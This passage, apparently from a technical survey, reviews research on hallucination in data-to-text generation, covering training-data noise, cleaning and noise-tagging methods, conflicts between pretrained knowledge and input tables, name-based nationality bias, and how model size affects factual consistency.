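It is also possible to change the data and leave the text alone. In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) did this for the restaurant descriptions in E2E. Parikh and colleagues graded this dataset as clean, but up to 40% of its examples omit or add something. A script worked out which facts each description actually expressed and rewrote the input to match. Dušek and colleagues then trained a recurrent network without pretraining on several versions of the data. These are its slot error rates on the original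 test set, with and without a component that picks the most accurate of several candidate outputs:

| Training data | Without the component | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Only additions corrected | 13.1% | 3.1% |
| Only omissions corrected | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Both corrected | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Cleaning the training data removed 94% of the errors without the component and 97% with it. The networks were not pretrained. Nearly all the errors were omissions, and even the network trained on the original data almost never added facts that weren't in the input, although some of its references did. This is possibly because many test inputs contained all eight possible attributes, which left little to add. The result is therefore only weak evidence about hallucination, though it strongly supports the claim that networks learn systematic noise.

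Cleaning also reduced SC-LSTM's error rate only slightly, from 31.5% to 29.4%. Dušek and colleagues suspect that SC-LSTM needs training text with more values replaced by placeholders than their data allowed.

*uFACT* (Anders, Coca and Byrne, 2022) fine-tuned the pretrained model T5 on a large, noisy version of WebNLG and on a faithful subset one fifth the size. Using the subset raised T5's PARENT score from 33.3 to 43.6. This probably overstates what cleaning would achieve on ordinary data, because the noisy version may have included deliberately corrupted examples. It had about 100,000 examples, while WebNLG itself has about 18,000, and the faithful examples came from data made to train an error detector.

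Their other results suggest that noise in the target dataset does more harm than noise in extra training data. Adding noisy infobox data from another source to the faithful WebNLG subset raised PARENT further, to 46.5, slightly more than adding a cleaner version of the same data (45.3). But when WebNLG itself was noisy, adding clean data from two other sources raised the score only to 37.5. Each input began with a tag naming its dataset, which may have helped T5 keep the noisy data separate. This suggests that someone with a few hundred examples would gain more from cleaning those than from cleaning any extra data.

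### Training only on the cleanest examples

If references vary in quality, one can keep only the best. Liu and colleagues ranked WikiPerson's references by their number of unsupported items per word and fine-tuned BART on the cleanest 5%, about 12,500 examples:

| Training data for BART | PARENT | Unsupported items per 100 words | BLEU | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.5 | 9.9 | 31.2 | 81.6 |
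| Random 5% | 52.5 | 9.4 | 26.8 | 61.7 |
| Cleanest 5% | 59.3 | 1.8 | 11.8 | 46.7 |
| Random 1% | 51.9 | 8.7 | 11.2 | 50.1 |
| Cleanest 1% | 49.7 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 32.1 |

A model trained on the cleanest 5% of the data scored almost 7 PARENT points higher than one trained on the full dataset, and still covered 98.9% of the table entries. Training on a random 5% did no better than training on the full dataset, so the gain came from the quality of the references. BLEU fell sharply, which is expected when the model stops reproducing the noise in the test references.

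The same idea failed in *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020), which trained a recurrent network from scratch on the cleanest 20% of WikiBio, about 117,000 examples. PARENT precision was barely higher than with the full dataset (76.3 versus 75.9), while recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7 and BLEU from 41.0 to 31.9.

Pretraining could explain the difference. BART already produces fluent English, so it needs the selected examples only to learn the task, while Filippova's network had to learn English from the examples that remained. If so, pretraining makes it practical to discard noisy data. But the two studies also used different datasets and measures of noise, and no one ran the same selection with and without pretraining. Even with BART, selection had a limit, since training on the cleanest 1% gave a lower PARENT score than training on a random 1%.

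### Labelling the noise instead of removing it

Filippova's main method keeps every example and tells the model how noisy each one is. During training, each table starts with one of five tags, which mark examples from least to most noisy. When the trained model describes a new table, the table always gets the tag for the least noisy examples. The model can therefore learn ordinary English from all the references while associating unsupported statements with the other tags.

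Filippova tried two ways of scoring the noise in a reference $y$ for a table $x$. The simpler one is the share of the reference's distinct words that the table lacks:

$$hal_{WO}(x,y) = 1 - \frac{|W_y \cap W_x|}{|W_y|}$$

where $W_x$ and $W_y$ are the sets of words in the table and the reference. The other uses two copies of the same network, one that receives the table and one that has learned only from the references. Much like Miao and colleagues' margin, it compares their predictions for each word:

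$$hal_{LM}(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t} \big[\, \tilde{y}_t \neq y_t \ \text{ and } \ p_{LM}(y_t) > p_{LM_x}(y_t) \,\big]$$

A word counts as noise if the network with the table predicted a different word, $\tilde{y}_t$, and gave the actual word a lower probability than the network without the table did.

Suppose a table gives the name Jean Petit and the occupation writer, and the reference is "Jean Petit is a French writer". Three of the six words ("is", "a" and "French") are missing from the table, so the first score is 0.5. Under the second score, only "French" should count, because the network with the table predicts "writer" after "a", while the other network gives some probability to a nationality. The second score would then be 1/6, or about 0.17.

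The second score can also account for reasonable inferences. One reference described Ozren Nedoklan as a Yugoslav footballer and manager, although his table had no occupation field. The first score was high, but the second was 0 because the network could infer the occupations from his clubs and his years as a manager.

Raters judged descriptions of 200 tables:

| Model | Fully faithful | Fully or mostly faithful | Table cells covered |
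|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Word-overlap tags | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Language-model tags | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

Without pretraining, the word-overlap tags gave the most faithful output, and the language-model tags gave a smaller gain with no loss of coverage. Fluency also rose slightly, from 90% to 93% and 96%. In the same test, confident decoding, also without pretraining, produced fully faithful output 68% of the time, with lower coverage (4.1 cells).

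A single tag per example is imprecise, because most noisy references are partly right. For example, the reference for the cyclist Kian Emadi matches his infobox on name and sport but adds a birth date and nationality that the infobox lacks. In *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021) therefore labelled individual words. A word that occurs in the table scores 1. Any other word scores higher the more often it appears alongside one of the table's entries elsewhere in the dataset, so "footballer" can score higher when the table names a club. They averaged the scores within each phrase and labelled its words as unsupported if the average was 0.4 or less. These labels agreed with human judgement for 87.5% of words.

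Their network has three decoders, and it combines their internal states:

$$h_t = \omega_c h_t^{\text{content}} + \omega_h h_t^{\text{hallucination}} + \omega_f h_t^{\text{fluency}}$$

During training, the fluency decoder always has a weight of 0.5. The other 0.5 goes to the content decoder when the next word is supported and to the hallucination decoder when it is unsupported. The unsupported words therefore mostly train the hallucination decoder, which Rebuffel and colleagues can give less weight when they generate text. They used weights of 0.4 for the content decoder, 0.1 for the hallucination decoder and 0.5 for the fluency decoder.

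On WikiBio, their program labelled 23.8% of the words in the references as unsupported, compared with 4.2% in the output of a standard network and 1.4% in the output of their three-decoder network. Training a network on truncated references reduced this to 0.7%, but that network sometimes wrote very little, such as "wayne r. dynes is a professor." for the historian Wayne R. Dynes. Human judges found 86.1% of its sentences factual, compared with 76.6% for the three-decoder network, but its descriptions covered fewer table cells on average (4.07 compared with 4.46).

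Rebuffel and colleagues also trained models on ToTTo's original, uncorrected sentences. Judges rated 55.9% of the three-decoder network's outputs fully factual, compared with 20.6% for the standard network and 32.4% for Filippova's word-overlap tags. All the published percentages are consistent with 34 outputs per model, so the sample was probably small.

### Pretraining and treatment together

Liu and colleagues tested a treatment with and without pretraining, which makes it possible to compare the two. During training, they added the unsupported names, places and dates from each reference to the model's input. Frank Lino's input, for example, would include the Bonanno family, so the model would no longer learn to produce the name from nothing. The input also included a plan listing the order of the entries. For new tables, the model received only the table and a plan generated by another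 model. The PARENT scores were:

| Model | Ordinary training | With the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer from scratch | 51.9 | 54.8 |
| BART | 52.5 | 56.8 |

Pretraining alone added 0.7 points, the treatment alone added 2.9, and the two together added 4.9. The treatment therefore helped more than pretraining, and it worked at least as well on the pretrained model. Three annotators confirmed the effect on BART, marking 20.9% of the words in its ordinary output as hallucinated, compared with 8.1% after the treatment. The descriptions became half as long but still covered 99.7% of the table entries.

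The treatment also worked with only 100 examples, cutting BART's unsupported items from 7.7 to 0.8 per 100 words and raising its PARENT score from 25.5 to 40.5. This is the best evidence here on data that are both scarce and noisy, although Liu and colleagues did not train the other Transformer on so few examples. A plan without the added items raised PARENT to 37.2, so part of that gain came from the plan. But the output still had 4.3 unsupported items per 100 words, so most of the remaining improvement in faithfulness came from accounting for the noise.

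## When does knowledge from pretraining override the table?

Parametric knowledge, the facts stored in a model's weights from its training, can conflict with the table. If an infobox gives someone's birthplace as Berlin but the training text gave it as Vienna, the model may write Vienna. That is an intrinsic error, even if Vienna is correct. Tests with deliberately false inputs show that pretrained models make such errors, mostly when the true fact is very familiar. But the familiar fact can also come from the fine-tuning data, and noisy fine-tuning data can teach a model to ignore its input.

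### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

Most test tables are true, so a model that ignores the table and recalls the fact gets the same credit as one that copies it. Suppose a model takes a value from the table with probability $g$ and otherwise relies on memory, which supplies the true value with probability $k$. Its accuracy on true tables and on tables with altered values is then

$$A_{\text{true}} = g + (1 - g)\,k, \qquad A_{\text{altered}} = g$$

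With $g = 0.8$ and $k = 0.9$, the pretrained model gets 98% of values right on true tables and 80% on altered ones. A model with no useful memory that copies correctly 90% of the time gets 90% on both. This second model follows the table more often but scores lower on an ordinary test, where the tables are true.

Facts memorised in pretraining can also raise BLEU and PARENT scores if they appear in the reference but not in the table. A likely example comes from news summarisation. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) reports that a pretrained language model made suspiciously confident predictions of some words in CNN and Daily Mail summaries, without fine-tuning or the article as input. The model had probably memorised certain articles along with their summaries.

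### Shuffled graphs and false facts

In *Investigating Pretrained Language Models for Graph-to-Text Generation*, Ribeiro, Schmitt and colleagues (2020) tested how much T5 depends on the structure of its input. They used the smallest T5, with 60 million weights, and three datasets: small graphs of facts (WebNLG), graphs of scientific terms paired with paper abstracts (AGENDA), and graphs that represent the meaning of a sentence (AMR).

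Tags normally mark the parts of each fact in WebNLG. Ribeiro and colleagues replaced them with a neutral separator, so that only the order of the words showed that Berlin is the capital of Germany and not the reverse. This alone lowered scores by just 2–4%. They then trained another version of T5 on inputs with all the names and relations in random order, and tested each version on the kind of input it had learned from. The BLEU scores were:

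| Input | AMR | WebNLG | AGENDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 36.8 | 63.4 | 19.9 |
| Shuffled | 15.6 | 61.5 | 19.1 |

Shuffling the WebNLG graphs destroyed their structure but lowered the score by less than two points. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that T5 matches the names in the input with sentences about them from pretraining or fine-tuning. WebNLG contains a lot of common knowledge, while AMR sentences are more specific and their graphs are about four times as large.

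The small drop on WebNLG probably overstates the role of memory. Given "Arrabbiata sauce", "country" and "Italy" in any order, a reader who had never heard of the sauce could still work out that it comes from Italy. BLEU is also a poor test of whether entities are in the right roles, because "Berlin's capital is Germany" shares most of its words with the true sentence. The gap between the two versions grew with the number of facts in the graph, especially in unfamiliar domains, so T5 seems to use the structure more when that structure is harder to guess.

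Ribeiro and colleagues then reversed some true facts and gave them to both versions. They published six false inputs:

| False statement in the input | T5 trained on ordered input | T5 trained on shuffled input |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is part of California | reported | corrected |
| The capital of Berlin is Germany | reported | corrected |
| The capital of Rome is Italy | reported | corrected |
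| The capital of Austin is Texas | reported | corrected |
| Leinster is part of Dublin | reported | reported |
| The United States is part of Amarillo, Texas | corrected | corrected |

The version trained on ordered input reported five of the six falsehoods and silently corrected the sixth, which placed the United States inside Amarillo. The other version reported only the falsehood about Leinster, the Irish province that contains Dublin, and corrected the other five.

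The five corrections by the shuffled version are weak evidence that memory overrides the input. That version had learned to ignore order, so "Berlin, capital, Germany" was not a false statement under its training, and the true reading was the sensible one. Only the ordered version was given clearly false statements, and it failed to report one of the six. The six were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true failure rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%. There was also no version of T5 with random starting weights, so the corrections could come from facts in WebNLG's training set rather than from pretraining.

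T5 can depend heavily on the order of the input facts when it has been trained on only one order. Hoyle, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Promoting Graph Awareness in Linearized Graph-to-Text Generation*, rearranged the WebNLG facts at test time without changing their content. The BLEU score of a larger T5 fell from 62.6 to 54.0 in familiar domains and from 44.7 to 39.2 in new ones. When they also varied the order during training, the score on rearranged inputs in familiar domains was 59.4. Some of the drop may only reflect output that orders the facts differently from the reference. The rest shows that T5 is sensitive to how its input is arranged, which doesn't mean that it would report a surprising fact correctly.

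### Real, swapped and invented people

*The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) reports how people judged the entries in a much larger test, a competition for data-to-text systems. Each input had two to seven facts and came in three versions. The factual version might give Barack Obama's birth year as 1961. The counterfactual version replaced his name with another real one, so that 1961 became Lady Gaga's birth year. The fictional version used names and values made up by a language model, such as Wonyer Lator and the birth year 4397.

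At least two crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 7. One question was whether the text contained only information from the table. These are the average English scores on that question, with 360 inputs in each column:

| System | Main components | Factual | Counterfactual | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | rules, Mixtral-8x7B | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | rules, Mistral-7B | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 |
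| DCU-NLG-PBN | Mistral-7B | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 |
| RDFpyrealb | rules only | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 |
| OSU CompLing | Llama-2-7B | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | rules, small T5 | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 |

On counterfactual inputs, scores fell by 0.28 to 0.57 points for every system with a pretrained model, and by 0.08 for the purely rule-based one. Completeness scores fell less, by at most 0.30. Three systems also wrote in Spanish, and their Spanish scores for added information fell by 0.28 to 0.48 points.

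RDFpyrealb is a useful control because it has no parametric knowledge. If the drop in scores came from raters disliking false statements about celebrities, RDFpyrealb's scores should have fallen too. The drop therefore probably comes from the pretrained models, or at least from the text they generated.

Memory does not fully explain the lower scores on counterfactual inputs. Nothing in the training text could have contradicted the facts about Wonyer Lator, so if memory were the only cause, scores on fictional inputs should have returned to the factual level. SaarLST's nearly did, but two other systems scored lower on fictional inputs than on counterfactual ones, which suggests that they had trouble with strange names and values in general. Grammar scores also fell on counterfactual inputs for all five systems with pretrained models, by 0.23 to 0.57 points, although knowing Lady Gaga's real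 birth year should not affect grammar.

The absolute scores are less reliable than the differences. RDFpyrealb, which uses rules to build sentences from the input, scored below three of the pretrained systems on factual inputs. Sedoc and colleagues suspect that its clumsy English lowered its accuracy ratings. Human-written texts, available for part of the factual data, averaged only 5.05.

Most of the models in the competition had about 7 billion weights and are now old. *The Table Says Otherwise* (Wang and Liu, 2026) is a benchmark that applies the same idea to questions about tables. It uses two versions of a database about countries, football clubs and players, with the same structure and links between tables but with altered values in one version. Its 214 questions range from looking up one value to combining several tables and dates. The altered values remove any help from memory, so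 the gap in accuracy between the two versions corresponds to $(1 - g)\,k$ in the formula above. Wang and Liu found that models may still fall back on prior knowledge when a table contradicts familiar facts, which agrees with Hu and colleagues' 2026 test on questions about scientists. However, a short factual question may prompt more recall than an instruction to report the data in a table.

### Why a model keeps the familiar answer

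The most detailed experiments on such conflicts used questions about text passages. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned T5 on questions with retrieved passages, then replaced the answer in each test passage with another name, place, date or number of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

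They considered only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions for which the model gave the original answer and $p_s$ is the share for which it gave the substitute. If the model gives the original 20% of the time, the substitute 50% of the time and some other answer 30% of the time, the ratio is $20/70$, or 29%. The ratio excludes the other answers, although most of them are also wrong.

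Larger models kept the original answer more often. As T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50%, both on questions from the fine-tuning data and on new questions whose answers appeared in that data. Much of this memory probably came from fine-tuning, so the increase may not mean that more pretrained knowledge makes a model less faithful. In a separate comparison, the ratio was 29.5% for questions from the fine-tuning data and 1.5% for new questions with new answers, although T5's pretraining text presumably covered both. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) uses the same kind of comparison to separate what a model remembers from pretraining from what it remembers from fine-tuning.

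The low figure could also mean that T5 did not know the original answers to the new questions and had found them in the passages. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratio can't distinguish a model that follows the passage from one that has no remembered answer. In Longpre and colleagues' tests, the ratio for new questions with new answers rose for the largest models, as one would expect if they had learned more of the answers in pretraining.

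The quality of the fine-tuning data strongly affected how much T5 relied on memory. When Longpre and colleagues trained it with less relevant passages, it relied more on memory at test time, even though the test passages contained an answer. Training with passages that always contained the answer kept this reliance very low. A question paired with a passage that lacks its answer is noisy in the same way as an infobox paired with a divergent reference. So besides teaching a model to fill gaps in a table, training on noisy references may make it more likely to replace values that the table does have.

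Longpre and colleagues largely removed the problem by adding altered passages to the training data, equal to a quarter of the original set, with the substitute as the correct answer. The ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on questions from the fine-tuning data and from 9.3% to 0.6% on questions about news articles. Accuracy with unaltered passages rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on new questions with new answers, but fell by six points on the training questions. One could do the same for tables by changing a birthplace in both the infobox and the reference, so that memory no longer helps.

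A model that can only select words from the passage almost never gave the original answer. But it chose the wrong words at least 15% of the time, and 27% of the time on the news questions. Similarly, a copy mechanism in a table-to-text model can keep a club learned in pretraining out of the sentence and still copy the wrong club from the table.

More evidence in the input also helps. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, memorisation stayed low when a model received several retrieved passages at once, but remained between 2% and 15% even after every passage had been altered.

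### Nationalities guessed from names

Pretraining may weaken accidental links like the one between Walter and pilots, but it also creates links between names and facts. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord found in *You are grounded!* that models could associate a first name with one famous person, such as Donald with Trump, and that changing a name in a passage could change a model's answers about it.

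Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, traced one such link from pretraining into summaries. They collected the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people, each of which gave the person's nationality, and replaced only the name with one from another country. In one case, they changed the name of the French sprinter Antoine Richard to Naoki Tsukahara, but the paragraph still described him as "a former athlete from France". BART, fine-tuned on XSum, wrote in its summary that Tsukahara was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

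A summary counted as wrong if it gave the nationality that went with the new name. Ladhak and colleagues also tested each model before fine-tuning, by having it complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of …" with no other information. The results depended on where the name came from:

| Measure | American names | European | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, wrong nationality in summary | 2.8% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 3.7% |
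| PEGASUS, wrong nationality in summary | 0.6% | 1.4% | 4.6% | 1.6% |
| BART, country guessed from name alone | 14.3% | 54.5% | 71.2% | 35.3% |
| PEGASUS, country guessed from name alone | 12.3% | 18.5% | 44.0% | 15.7% |

The countries a model could guess most easily from a name were also the ones it most often inserted into summaries, with a correlation of about 0.8 for both models. The models made these guesses before any fine-tuning, which is good evidence that the errors originate in pretraining, even without a model trained from scratch for comparison. Names from outside Wikipedia gave a similar pattern, so the models were not just recalling particular people. The rate was 32% for Vietnamese names and 26% for Chinese ones, compared with 4% for German and 2% for French.

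Fine-tuning affected how often the errors appeared. PEGASUS made fewer of them, probably because it copied about eight words at a time from the article, while BART copied only about two. Training BART on CNN and Daily Mail or New York Times summaries, which are less noisy than XSum, also lowered the rates. Training small added layers instead of all of BART's weights cut the overall rate from 12.9% to 6.7%, and ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the reference, fell only from 36.4 to 35.1. None of these changes altered which nationalities had the highest rates.

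Later work on summaries has had some success in reducing this pattern. *AdvSumm* (2025) describes a form of adversarial training that greatly lowered BART's rates for Asian countries, though they rose slightly for a few pairs of countries. Attributes other than nationality are also affected. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) found a significant gender bias in the hallucinations of seven summarisers, but little gender or racial bias in which content they included.

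Pretraining may matter less for other kinds of bias. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues reduced the stereotypes in pretrained models before fine-tuning them on two classification tasks. This changed the results little, and the fine-tuning data explained the remaining bias better. However, a classifier only chooses a label, while a summariser or table-to-text model can write any association it has learned.

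Biographies usually state a nationality soon after the name, so a model will often have learned from the references to write one even when the infobox does not include it. The name may then be the strongest clue the model has. For Frank Lino, who was born in Brooklyn, a model that relied on the name could write "an Italian", which would be less faithful than "an American".

### Should a model add what it knows?

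Additions from memory are sometimes welcome. Maynez and colleagues argue for accepting true ones in news summaries, which is reasonable because a summary is meant to inform someone who may not have followed the story. For example, a reader might be glad to have the election year that GPT added to the story about Zac Goldsmith.

Memorized knowledge can also protect against bad inputs. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number with something absurd, such as a person's name, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. They note that this could make such systems partly resistant to obviously false information planted in their sources.

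A reader cannot tell which additions are true, and most of the hallucinated summaries that Maynez and colleagues checked were not true. A rule that permits true additions is therefore useful only if someone checks them or the model is much more reliable than theirs.

In a medical record, even a true addition can do harm. Suppose a table lists a prescription for propranolol and the generated note adds "for high blood pressure". That is a common use of the drug, but doctors also prescribe it to prevent migraine. Even if the guess is right, the next doctor will think a colleague recorded it. "No known allergies" may also be true of a patient whose record has no entry for allergies, but it implies that somebody asked.

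Figures from memory cause a similar problem in financial reports. A model that describes a company's quarterly revenue might add the previous year's figure for comparison. That figure may have been correct when the training text appeared but restated since, and an auditor will not find it in the accounts supplied. The GEM raters' question about added information suits these uses because it covers true facts as well as false ones.

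Silent corrections are harder to defend than additions because they hide disagreements between sources. If a model reports the dates in Frederick Parker-Rhodes's infobox, an editor can notice that they conflict with his article and fix whichever source is wrong. If it substitutes dates from memory, the conflict stays in the data and readers can't see it in the text. A system could report the table's value and flag the conflict separately, which would keep the benefit of the model's knowledge. The system should not decide which value is right by itself, because a correct table listing a company's new chief executive conflicts with older training text just as an incorrect table would.

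## Do broader pretraining and larger models reduce grounding errors?

Larger models tend to make fewer grounding errors, with most of the improvement coming from scaling up small models. There is much less evidence that more varied pretraining text helps by itself. The two effects are hard to separate because newer models are usually larger and also trained on more text from more kinds of sources. For example, T5-3B scored well above BERT-to-BERT on ToTTo, but it differs from BERT in size, training task, and the amount and variety of its pretraining text. A few experiments hold some of these factors fixed.

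### BERT with and without Wikipedia

Parikh and colleagues varied only the pretraining text. The usual BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, which contains the unrevised versions of ToTTo's test sentences, so they pretrained a second BERT on the books alone. After fine-tuning on ToTTo, both models had a PARENT score of 52.6, and their BLEU scores were almost the same (43.9 for books alone, 44.0 with Wikipedia).

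Annotators then checked 500 outputs from each model. An output was faithful if the table or one of the references supported everything in it. For comparison, the annotators also judged a human-written reference against the table and the other references. About half of the test tables had a set of headers that also occurred in the training data, and the rest had unfamiliar ones. These are the shares of faithful sentences:

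| Text | All tables | Familiar headers | Unfamiliar headers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 93.6% | 96.5% | 91.4% |
| BERT, books only | 76.2% | 78.7% | 74.2% |
| BERT, books and Wikipedia | 73.6% | 81.1% | 66.6% |

Both models were significantly less faithful than the references. The only significant difference between the models was on unfamiliar tables, where adding Wikipedia lowered faithfulness by 7.6 points. That result is borderline, because the gap has a standard error of about 4 points and a p-value of about 0.06 if each output counts once. The annotators also rated fluency and coverage, so this was one of several comparisons. On familiar tables, the Wikipedia version was slightly ahead.

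If the effect is real, the test sentences may explain it. A model that reproduces a memorized Wikipedia sentence scores better on WikiBio, whose references come straight from Wikipedia, but worse on ToTTo, where annotators deleted unsupported parts such as Gabriele Becker's national title. The model may also rely more on memory for tables with unfamiliar headers, because fine-tuning teaches it less about them. However, Parikh and colleagues did not check whether the extra errors matched the deleted phrases. On unfamiliar tables, the Wikipedia version was also slightly less fluent and covered fewer of the highlighted cells (83.8% compared with 86.4%), so it may just have been a slightly worse model.

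This comparison shows that adding a large factual corpus need not make a model more faithful. It does not isolate the effect of breadth, because Wikipedia adds a lot of text as well as a new kind of text, and ToTTo itself comes from Wikipedia. Leaving Wikipedia out does not prevent inventions either. The reference for one table says that Western Province lost the 1939 Currie Cup match to Transvaal, but the books-only model wrote that Western Province won and that it was the first Currie Cup.

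The input affected scores far more than the choice of pretraining text did. The books-only model scored 52.6 on PARENT when given the highlighted cells with the page and section titles, 42.6 when given the cells without the titles, and 30.7 when given the whole table with the titles.

### Twelve models in five families

Mahapatra and Garain (2024), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, compared models of different sizes within the same family. They fine-tuned twelve models on each of five datasets, training only small added layers, and scored the output with four automatic measures. One of these, AlignScore, uses a trained classifier to estimate how well one text supports another, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are its scores for the largest model in each family:

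| Model | Weights | E2E | WebNLG | WikiTableText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 0.4 billion | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| T5-large | 0.75 billion | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| BLOOM | 7 billion | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| OPT | 13 billion | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.61 |

On E2E, the two smallest models beat OPT, which is at least 17 times as large. E2E is large and uniform, with about 37,000 restaurant descriptions that use only 4,500 distinct words. The small models fell behind on WikiTableText, which has about 13,000 sentences on all kinds of topics, with 24,000 distinct words. This fits the earlier comparisons of pretrained models with copying networks, in which pretraining helped most on unfamiliar inputs.

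To measure the effect of size within a family, Mahapatra and Garain compared the scores $f_1$ and $f_2$ of the smallest and largest models, which have $m_1$ and $m_2$ weights:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\log(f_2/f_1)}{\log(m_2/m_1)}$$

On WebNLG, T5's AlignScore rose from 0.546 with 0.22 billion weights to 0.721 with 0.75 billion, or about 17% per doubling in size. OPT's score rose only about 2% per doubling between 2.7 and 13 billion weights, and Llama 2's gain was essentially zero.

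Differences between model families were often larger than differences within them. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored higher on AlignScore than the 13-billion-parameter OPT on all five datasets. Llama 2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens and OPT on about 180 billion, so the amount of text may have mattered more than the number of parameters. But the two families also differ in the kind of text used and in other details of their training.

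Three graduate students checked 20 texts per model and dataset for incorrect or irrelevant facts. On E2E, they found errors in 15% of T5-large's texts, 16% of OPT-13B's and 12% of Llama 2-13B's. On WikiTableText, the rates were 32%, 14% and 17%. The pattern agrees with the automatic scores, but 20 texts are too few to be sure of even the gap between 32% and 14%. The percentages are also hard to interpret, because a majority vote on 20 texts can only give multiples of 5%, and most of the published figures are not multiples of 5%.

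Mahapatra and Garain also found that consistency fell as the references diverged from their inputs. They measured the divergence between an input $s$ and a reference $r$ as

$$\text{div}(s, r) = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(s, r)}{\max(|s|, |r|)}$$

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, not necessarily side by side. They sorted test examples into five groups by this measure, and all six models they tested did worse on the more divergent groups. Larger models stayed ahead of smaller ones in the same family.

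This is weaker evidence of harm than the experiments that changed the training references. The groups divide the test data, so they don't show what a model learns from divergent examples. The divergence measure also counts harmless differences in wording. For the input "name Frank Lino born Brooklyn" and the reference "Frank Lino was born in Brooklyn", the longest shared sequence has four words and the divergence is 0.33, although the input supports the whole sentence. The automatic measures mostly compared the output with the reference instead of the input, so a faithful output could score poorly because its reference was unusual.

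### A curve that levels off

The best evidence on size alone comes from Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*. One of the three families they tested, Pythia, has eight models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. Despite the title, inconsistency generally fell as the models grew. "Exponentially" refers to the shape of the decline:

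$$F(x) = C e^{\beta x} + D$$

Here $x$ is the number of weights in billions, $D$ is the inconsistency that remains however large the model is, and $C$ is the part that increasing the model's size can remove. Where the fit was good, $\beta$ lay between −1.8 and −0.6. If $\beta$ is −1, a model with 1 billion weights has 37% of the removable inconsistency, and one with 3 billion has 5%. Mahapatra and colleagues conclude that the curve levels off at about 3–4 billion weights.

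Mahapatra and colleagues compared an exponential curve with a power law, $Ax^{\alpha} + B$, which declines more gradually and is the usual form for a model's prediction loss. The exponential curve fitted better in most cases, but each fit used only five to eight models to estimate three parameters. For BLOOM, which had five models, both curves often failed the test of fit. They also used only automatic measures, with no human judgements.

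Whether inconsistency rose or fell with model size depended on how the models picked their words. In the main experiments, the models drew each word at random from the most probable options, up to a combined probability of 95%. When they searched for the most probable text instead, inconsistency on E2E and on a video-game dataset rose with size. Mahapatra and colleagues suggest that this search may reinforce errors in the training data, or that larger models overfit narrow datasets.

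The reversal may mean that some of the benefit of size comes from the random draws. A small model that spreads its probability over several birthplaces will sometimes draw a wrong one, even if it gives the right one the highest probability. A larger model that puts more of its probability on the right one will make this error less often. Always taking the most probable word could avoid such errors without a larger model.

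These tests also use tables of true facts, so they can't detect one possible drawback of larger models. In Longpre and colleagues' question-answering experiments, larger models more often gave an answer learned in training when the passage contradicted it.

### Prompted models on fresh data

Public test sets such as WebNLG may be part of a model's pretraining text. To avoid this, Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, collected new data from public sources between November 2023 and January 2024. The data included 100 test inputs each for weather forecasts, phone specifications, ice hockey games, health statistics and Wikidata entries. There were no reference texts, so annotators and GPT-4 compared each output with its input.

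They prompted three open models with 7 billion weights, and GPT-3.5, without giving examples or fine-tuning:

| Model | Any error, by GPT-4 | Any error, by people | Contradicts the data, by people | Not checkable, by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 94.0% | 85.6% | 53.2% | 57.4% |
| Mistral | 93.0% | 81.2% | 53.6% | 49.6% |
| Zephyr | 89.4% | 75.6% | 46.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 60.6% | 38.0% | 28.8% |

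The last two columns correspond roughly to intrinsic and extrinsic errors. The mix of errors depended on the input. On short, simple Wikidata entries, the models made about 1.0 uncheckable statements per output but only 0.11 that contradicted the data. Weather forecasts, which had much longer inputs, had more than eight errors each on average. Prompted models could therefore copy a few facts reliably and still add others that weren't in the data, as one would expect if pretraining helps models report entries but also encourages them to fill gaps.

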